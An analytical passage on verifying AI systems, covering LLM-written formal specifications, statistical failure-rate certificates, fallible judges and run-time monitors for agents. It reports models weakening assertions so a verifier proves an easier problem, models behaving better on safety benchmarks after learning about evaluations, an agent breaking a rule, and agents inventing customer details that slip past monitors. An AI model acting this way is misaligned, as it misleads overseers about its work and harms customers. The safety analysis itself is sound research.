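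For all six models, the wrong outputs eliminated none of the specifications that had passed the correct examples. Yang and colleagues infer that such specifications are usually precise, at least for simple programs, but ten wrong outputs may be too few to expose the imprecise ones. The procedure also favours passing a specification, because it requires no proof when Gemini judges that the specification rejects an output.

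In LiveFMBench, the assertion to be proved is fixed in advance, so much of what the model writes is part of the proof. A false loop invariant does little harm, because Frama-C will fail to prove it. The danger is that the model changes the original code or assertions, so that Frama-C checks a different problem. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for such changes and found them in 18% to 73% of the answers on the newer programs, depending on the model. Excluding these answers lowered the measured success rate by about a fifth on average, and for Llama 3.3 on the newer programs it fell from 3.6% to 0.25%.

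Some of the changes were harmless, such as turning a variable into a named constant. Others weakened the assertion. In one program, the model had to prove that every element of an array is 0. It replaced this with a formula that also allows the value 1 at some positions, and Frama-C accepted the result. The change made no difference here, because the formula allows a 1 only at positions above 16 million and the array has fewer than 100,000 elements. But Frama-C would also have accepted a damaging change, as long as the new assertion was true of the program.

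Even the stricter check, which compares code and assertions, doesn't examine the assumptions that a model adds about a program's inputs. If one of those assumptions is contradictory, a verifier can prove anything from it.

### Which part of the task fails

The best model in Yang and colleagues' study, again Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote acceptable specifications for 46 of the 164 tasks, or 28%. GPT-5 did so for 15%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for only 1%. Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving did only slightly better than Gemini. They had written and cross-checked a specification for every task, and 50 of these passed the same test.

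The scoring explains part of this. A prover that succeeds on 99.9% of examples, with independent failures, will get through all 756 examples for a task less than half the time. Of Gemini's specifications, 100 passed the first example and 46 passed every example. Of the human specifications, 124 passed the first and 50 passed every one. So among specifications that passed the first example, Gemini's were about as likely as the human ones to pass the rest, although Gemini's may have passed the first mainly on the easier tasks.

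The study comes closer than any other described here to trying out the two imaginary aids. Each model first wrote its own specifications and its own proofs. Yang and colleagues then replaced one or the other with the best they had, which was the human specifications or Gemini as the prover. Averaged over the six models, the share of tasks that passed every correct example was:

| | Model's own proofs | Gemini's proofs |
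|---|---|---|
| Model's own specifications | 7.8% | 10.9% |
| Human specifications | 12.9% | 30.5% |

Better specifications alone add about 5 points and a better prover alone adds about 3, but both together add almost 23. A weak model usually fails at both parts, so fixing only one rarely rescues a task. We would expect this if neither obstacle alone were limiting success. However, Gemini was far from a verifier with unlimited computation. Even in the best case, 70% of tasks fail, and most of these are probably failures of proof, since experts had reviewed the specifications.

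How someone writes a specification also affects the proof. Experts used recursive helper functions in about 40% of their specifications. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the specifications without these functions, intending to preserve their meaning, the formulas became longer and Gemini proved substantially fewer of the examples.

The newest of the models dates from late 2025, and the models had three attempts at each proof, so current systems would probably do better. It is harder to say whether their specifications or their proofs have improved more.

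### Formulas that parse and mean something else

Dantas and colleagues conclude from their survey that specification is the "binding constraint" on proving things about agents. Their main evidence is the Planetarium benchmark, in which a model translates a description of a planning problem from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for starting situations, actions and goals. A program then checks whether each translation is equivalent to a reference version. GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right.

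Such mistakes are dangerous because no later step will reveal them. If the description specifies a red block on a blue one and a green block on the table, but the translation leaves out the green block, a planner can find a plan that provably reaches the translated goal. A verifier will confirm that plan wherever the green block ends up. In another study in the survey, GPT-5 judged very accurately whether plans met their requirements, but nobody had established that the formal models it wrote in the process described those plans correctly.

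Yang and colleagues found instead that their models mostly failed earlier, by writing Rocq that didn't compile. This happened to 36 of Gemini's 164 specifications and 151 of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Those that did compile were often right. Rocq is a much more demanding language than PDDL, which may explain the syntax errors. The models also had a working program in front of them, which settles any question the description leaves open. Few people who ask for a specification can also supply the finished program.

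The Planetarium result is a weak basis for a general claim about current AI. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and Dantas and colleagues give the figure their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one benchmark in a narrow field. Models have done better on other translation tasks. In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) cite a system that wrote hardware assertions with 89% correctness. They found that models write single assertions more reliably than full contracts, which state everything a piece of code assumes and guarantees. This is a problem for safety because a proof of one assertion doesn't cover anything else the program does, as the empty list example showed.

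### Bugs in systems that came with proofs

Benchmarks use small exercises, but researchers have also looked for bugs in larger verified systems. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or provide a service. Experts had written machine-checked proofs for all three. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

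All of the bugs were outside the protocols that the proofs covered. A few were in the specifications or the verification tools, but most were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk and the operating system. The proofs relied on false assumptions about how this code behaved. The verified version of zlib failed similarly, because of a module without theorems and a fault in Lean's runtime.

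This supports the prediction that proofs move errors elsewhere, but only some of those errors were in the specification, and most were false assumptions about the proven code's environment. One could prove some of these assumptions too by verifying the connecting code, and there is little reason not to if proofs take little effort. The proof would then rest on assumptions about the operating system and, if that were verified too, about the hardware. Each step removes a class of bugs and leaves fewer, more basic assumptions for people to check.

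Sixteen bugs in three research systems are too few to estimate proportions precisely. Experts had also thought about the specifications of those systems for a long time, whereas a developer who gets proofs automatically may spend much less time on theirs.

### Two bottlenecks in chip design

Hardware engineers have used formal verification for decades, and computation is still an obstacle for them. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) names two fundamental bottlenecks. One is specification, because engineers have to turn the intended design into precise properties and state their assumptions about the chip's environment. The other is computation, because the number of states in a design grows explosively with its size.

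A debugging experiment from their survey illustrates the first. Qayyum and colleagues planted 30 faults in three hardware components and had an AI system repair them using the written specifications. It repaired all 25 faults that didn't involve a changed constant. It repaired none of the other 5, because the specifications didn't mention the constants and more computation would not have supplied them.

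Equivalence checking illustrates the second. Engineers often need to show that an optimised circuit D′ behaves exactly like the original D. For circuits without memory, the whole specification is

$$\forall x:\ D'(x) = D(x).$$

The original design serves as the specification, so nobody has to decide what the circuit is for. The only difficulty is that a solver may not finish on large designs. AI systems help a little. Some researchers use them to invent better search strategies for solvers, and one project accepts a new strategy only if it yields certificates that an independent program can check. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a proof attempt may still take minutes or hours, which makes long rounds of trial and error slow.

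Computation can be the main obstacle even for a short program whose requirements are already formal. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, used nine aerospace control programs from Lockheed Martin, none longer than 251 lines of C. Engineers had already written the requirements formally. Earlier tools had proved 12 of them and refuted 17, but left the other 29, half the total, undecided, mainly because the calculations were too complex. The programs contain square roots, trigonometric functions and other nonlinear arithmetic, which automatic provers handle badly.

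Wang and colleagues' own system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the assertions and a separate verifier to check them. It found some violations that the earlier tools missed, but the models sometimes misread requirements. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the process.

### From programs to trained weights

Two differences limit what this evidence can show about proving a language model safe.

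The specifications in these experiments are easy compared with a specification of harm. Yang and colleagues' experts needed several person-weeks to write all 164 of theirs, which is perhaps an hour or two each. They knew exactly what each program should do and had to express it in Rocq. The methods used to grade these specifications would also help less with harm, because there is no reference formula for it and no working program to copy. Labelled examples would leave the same gaps as they do for a learned classifier. The software results show that people and AI systems make mistakes even with simple specifications, but they don't measure how much harder it is to specify harm.

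The proofs also differ, because programmers write code in a form they can reason about. They divide it into functions with separate jobs, and write a loop because they have some idea of what stays true from one pass to the next. A loop invariant makes that idea explicit, and the proof follows the structure of the code. The proof about adding up numbers needs two steps whether the loop runs ten times or a billion.

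Training produces weights that lower an error score, and no step requires a reason that anyone could write down. Gross and colleagues had to discover how their small transformer worked before they could shorten their proofs about it. An AI system that is good at proofs might speed up this search, but its success with Dafny or C is little evidence that it would, because those programs already had the structure that a proof relies on.

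Verifying software also takes less work partly because developers can replace a program that is hard to verify with a simpler one. A developer who wants a proof about an existing frontier model can't do this.

Making proofs easier to produce helps directly when a model outputs a program and its proof together, because the AI system can then use all the advantages of code. None of those advantages apply to a proof about the model's weights.

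## What weaker guarantees remove and what they leave

A developer who can't prove a claim about every prompt can still make a weaker one. They can estimate how often the model fails from a sample of its answers, or restrict what an agent can do while it runs, whatever its weights would lead it to try. Both methods avoid most of the computation that a proof about the weights would need, so we can use them to see how much difficulty remains without that computation.

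### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose that a chatbot fails on a randomly chosen prompt with unknown probability p. The chance that n independent trials produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. A chatbot that fails at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, and Großmann warns that even rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean trials.

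The 95% figure describes the method, not any single result. If the true failure rate is above 0.1%, a run of 3,000 trials still has up to a 5% chance of showing no failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, says that regulators and courts have to allow for this remaining risk. Repeated attempts increase the risk. Suppose 20 versions of a model all fail slightly more than 0.1% of the time. Each has almost a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and the developer could release that one.

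The bound also depends on the formula used to calculate it. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying controllers trained by trial and error, rejects the usual bell-curve approximation because it is unreliable for failure rates near zero. After a run with no failures, that approximation gives an upper bound of exactly 0, even if there were only ten trials. *Bounding the Black Box* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid but loose. For 3,000 trials with no failures, it gives a bound of 2.2%, 22 times the exact one, so a developer might abandon a model that is safe enough.

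### No weights, and no search over prompts

The calculation needs only the model's answers, so an outside auditor could do it through a web interface. The number of trials doesn't depend on the number of parameters or possible prompts, so the same 3,000 trials are enough whether the model accepts 10⁴⁷ prompts or infinitely many.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that a sound black-box verifier may have to try every prompt, because that argument concerns claims about all inputs, whereas a bound on the failure rate allows some inputs to fail. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider black-box statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, partly because companies keep model weights private and methods that analyse weights don't scale.

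Showing that a failure rate is very low still takes a lot of work. A large company can routinely generate three million answers, but a person judging one per minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Developers therefore usually have a program judge the answers.

### Which prompts, and how often

A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of prompts, D. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 test prompts were medical questions. With only 30 clean medical trials, the bound for medical questions is roughly 10%, so a company that builds a medical chatbot on this model can't claim the 0.1% bound.

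The trials also have to be independent. If the developer wrote 300 questions and reworded each one in ten ways, and the ten versions of each question always succeed or fail together, there are only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%.

Attackers don't draw their prompts from D. A prompt that makes up one in ten million ordinary requests hardly affects p, but an attacker who finds it can send it as often as they like. A model may also behave differently in tests. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures. These models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which could make measured failure rates too low.

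Lumos is a programming language for stating D precisely. In one example, the program links related harmful questions in a network, picks a random path through it, and asks the chatbot the questions in that order, so each path is one trial of a whole conversation. Other people can read the program, dispute it and change it. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and a fixed path doesn't react to the chatbot's answers as a real user would. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures only single answers from models without step-by-step reasoning, and notes that extending its method to conversations requires a model of how users respond. Such a model is a small part of the world model W that a proof of harmlessness would need.

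### A judge that misses failures

A judge, human or automated, also has to decide whether each answer is a failure. Let q be the rate at which the judge reports failures. The trials bound q, not p.

If the judge misses 10% of failures at random, then q = 0.9p. After 3,000 clean trials,

$$p \le \frac{0.1\%}{0.9} \approx 0.111\%,$$

which allows about 1,111 failures in a million uses instead of 1,000. This is a small correction, and the developer can make up for it with about 330 more trials.

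It is much worse if the judge misses one whole kind of failure. Suppose it detects all instructions for violence but never detects advice that is dangerous for a reader with an undiagnosed ulcer. If r is the rate of the second kind of failure and the judge raises no false alarms, then p = q + r, and the clean trials put no limit on r. If r is 5%, the 3,000 answers contain about 150 failures and the run still looks clean. A million uses would produce about 50,000 such failures. More trials wouldn't help, because three million would look just as clean.

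A developer can test the judge separately. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the same statistics to labelled malicious examples to bound the share that a language-model judge misses. If the judge catches all 300 examples, its miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The developer can then conclude that p is at most 0.1%/0.99, or about 0.101%. Either bound may be wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%.

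However, the 300 examples have to be a random sample of the failures that the chatbot produces. If it fails once in a thousand answers, people would have to examine about 300,000 answers to find them. Any kind of harm that the people doing the labelling don't recognise will also be missing from the examples, just as it would be missing from a learned specification.

For property (c), never giving harmful advice, sampling therefore makes specification a bigger obstacle than computation. Given a correct definition of harm that a computer could apply to each answer, a few thousand trials would bound how often the chatbot gives harmful advice. Without that definition, a faster computer would only check more answers against an incorrect one.

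### Certificates for real models

Researchers have begun to certify language models in this way. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) takes one dangerous question at a time and bounds the probability that the model's randomly sampled answer is harmful.

They first drew answers at random, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test, which was enough for somewhere between 11 and 95 answers. None was harmful, but with so few answers the upper bounds were between 3.8% and 28.4%. (They used a two-sided interval, for which the rule is about 3.7/n.)

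They then spent the same budget searching for harmful answers, using patterns in the model's internal activity to find them. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found gives a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, regardless of how the search found them. For one question, the lower bound for Llama 3.2 3B was 6 in ten million, while the upper bound from sampling was 4.9%. The true value could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

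In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of three words or phrases. One question asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the list included the name of a general-purpose networking package. An answer that called such hacking illegal and then mentioned the package counted as harmful, while a dangerous answer that named other software would have passed. The results are sound for property (b), never outputting certain strings, but they support conclusions about harm only to the extent that the list identifies harmful answers.

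*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the failure rate for a prompt, without statistical uncertainty. The tool always extends the most probable unfinished answer and sends finished answers to the judge. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 90%, the failures have 2%, and the remaining 8% is undecided. The failure rate must then lie between 2% and 10%. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which an outside auditor often lacks, and the undecided share may stay large for long answers.

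They did this for a random sample of prompts and obtained certificates for five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The three tasks concerned leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. With 95% confidence, for every model and task, the probability of a failing answer was above a chosen limit in at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues similarly found that a small model, Qwen-3 4B, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

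These models are much larger than the vision transformers that the best verifiers could not handle, so dropping the demand for proof over all inputs removes a great deal of computation. But the most informative of these certificates show that a model is dangerous, not that it is safe. Showing danger is also easier for the judge, because a lower bound on the failure rate still holds if the judge misses some failures. Only false alarms can undermine it. For a certificate of safety, the problem is missed failures. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the judge they chose.

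### Rules enforced while an agent runs

The other way to avoid a proof about the weights is to control an agent's actions. Suppose that an agent may write files only in a set of folders F and contact only the internet addresses on a list A. If aₜ is its action at step t, the rule is

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{files}(a_t) \subseteq F \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{addresses}(a_t) \subseteq A.$$

A program outside the model checks each action before the computer carries it out. This is the gate from the guaranteed safe AI approach, in the simple form that needs no proofs.

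Such rules are easy to state because they refer to things the computer already works with. Every request to write a file includes a location, and every connection has an address. Nobody has to define harm, and the world model only has to describe the computer. A run with 1,000 actions needs 1,000 checks, whether the AI model has a billion parameters or a trillion. The checker still has to handle details such as the location "project/../private", which begins with a permitted folder but leads out of it, so it must work out the final location before applying the rule.

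The checker has to be outside the model because an agent can understand a rule and still break it, as one of OpenAI's agents did during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

These rules don't cover harm that the agent can do through permitted actions. If it may email customers, it can send one of them dangerous advice, because the list of allowed addresses doesn't restrict what the email says. Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), who argue that when attackers manipulate the context an agent works in, fixed policies either let the attacks through or block legitimate requests.

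Harm can also build up over many steps. A rule might limit each request to 50 customer records, but 200 such requests copy 10,000 records. The developer can add a limit on the running total. A limit is harder to write for conversations that become dangerous as a whole even though every message is acceptable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes scoring the conversation as it develops, using signals such as how far it has drifted and how much sensitive information has accumulated. Somebody then has to decide what counts as sensitive and how high the score may go.

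Blocking an action may even cause harm. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup, which the rules permit, and then tries to save the new one to a server the rules don't allow. The checker correctly blocks the second action, so no rule is broken, but the data is lost.

### Safe steps and unfinished tasks

Dantas and colleagues found in their survey that translation into formal language is unreliable, and they consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. One system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took only milliseconds to check a rule. Another, ProbGuard, learns from past runs which situations tend to lead to violations. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks.

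But they stress that the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, because a monitor can't check actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. They also give their main findings on run-time enforcement the same low certainty rating as the translation figures.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies in the survey, tested whether blocking unsafe actions leads to safely completed tasks. It ran two small open-weight models through 2,970 simulated customer-service sessions for an airline and a shop. One rule required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an order. In some sessions, a monitor (the same language model with a different prompt) checked each action and could send it back for revision.

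By their measure, the monitor intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. But when the monitor's prompt included the shop's or airline's rules, the agents completed at most 4.7% of tasks correctly and without a violation. The monitored designs also used two to nearly three times as many tokens.

This study's figures don't support the claim that enforcement reduces safe completion, though Dantas and colleagues list the study as evidence for it. Without a monitor, the agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely, so the monitor didn't help much but didn't make things worse. The models were also poor at the work itself, completing 5% to 29% of tasks even when violations didn't count.

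Most violations in the shop came from invented customer or order numbers. In one session, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent entered "John Doe" and a made-up postcode, and the simulated shop accepted them. For the larger model, 93.7% of the shop sessions contained such an invention. Even if every unmonitored session contained one, about 90% of the monitored sessions did too. The 94% interception rate therefore probably leaves out most of these inventions.

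Better enforcement can steer a model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues describe a system called Agent-C that does this while the model is still writing its next action. With Agent-C, GPT-5 went from following the rules 84% of the time to 100%, and its task score rose from 66% to 71%. These tests also used simulated shops and airlines, and the results show that a low rate of safe completion isn't inevitable.

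The invented numbers themselves call for a rule that nobody had enforced. Sah and colleagues propose that a program should reject any identifier that doesn't appear in the results of the agent's earlier look-ups. If Iₜ is the set of identifiers found before step t, the rule is

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{ids}(a_t) \subseteq I_t.$$

An ordinary text search can check this without any proof about the model. The first look-up needs a separate rule because there are no earlier results, so the agent has to use what the customer typed. If the customer typed somebody else's name and postcode, every later identifier will be genuine, but the agent will still change a stranger's order.
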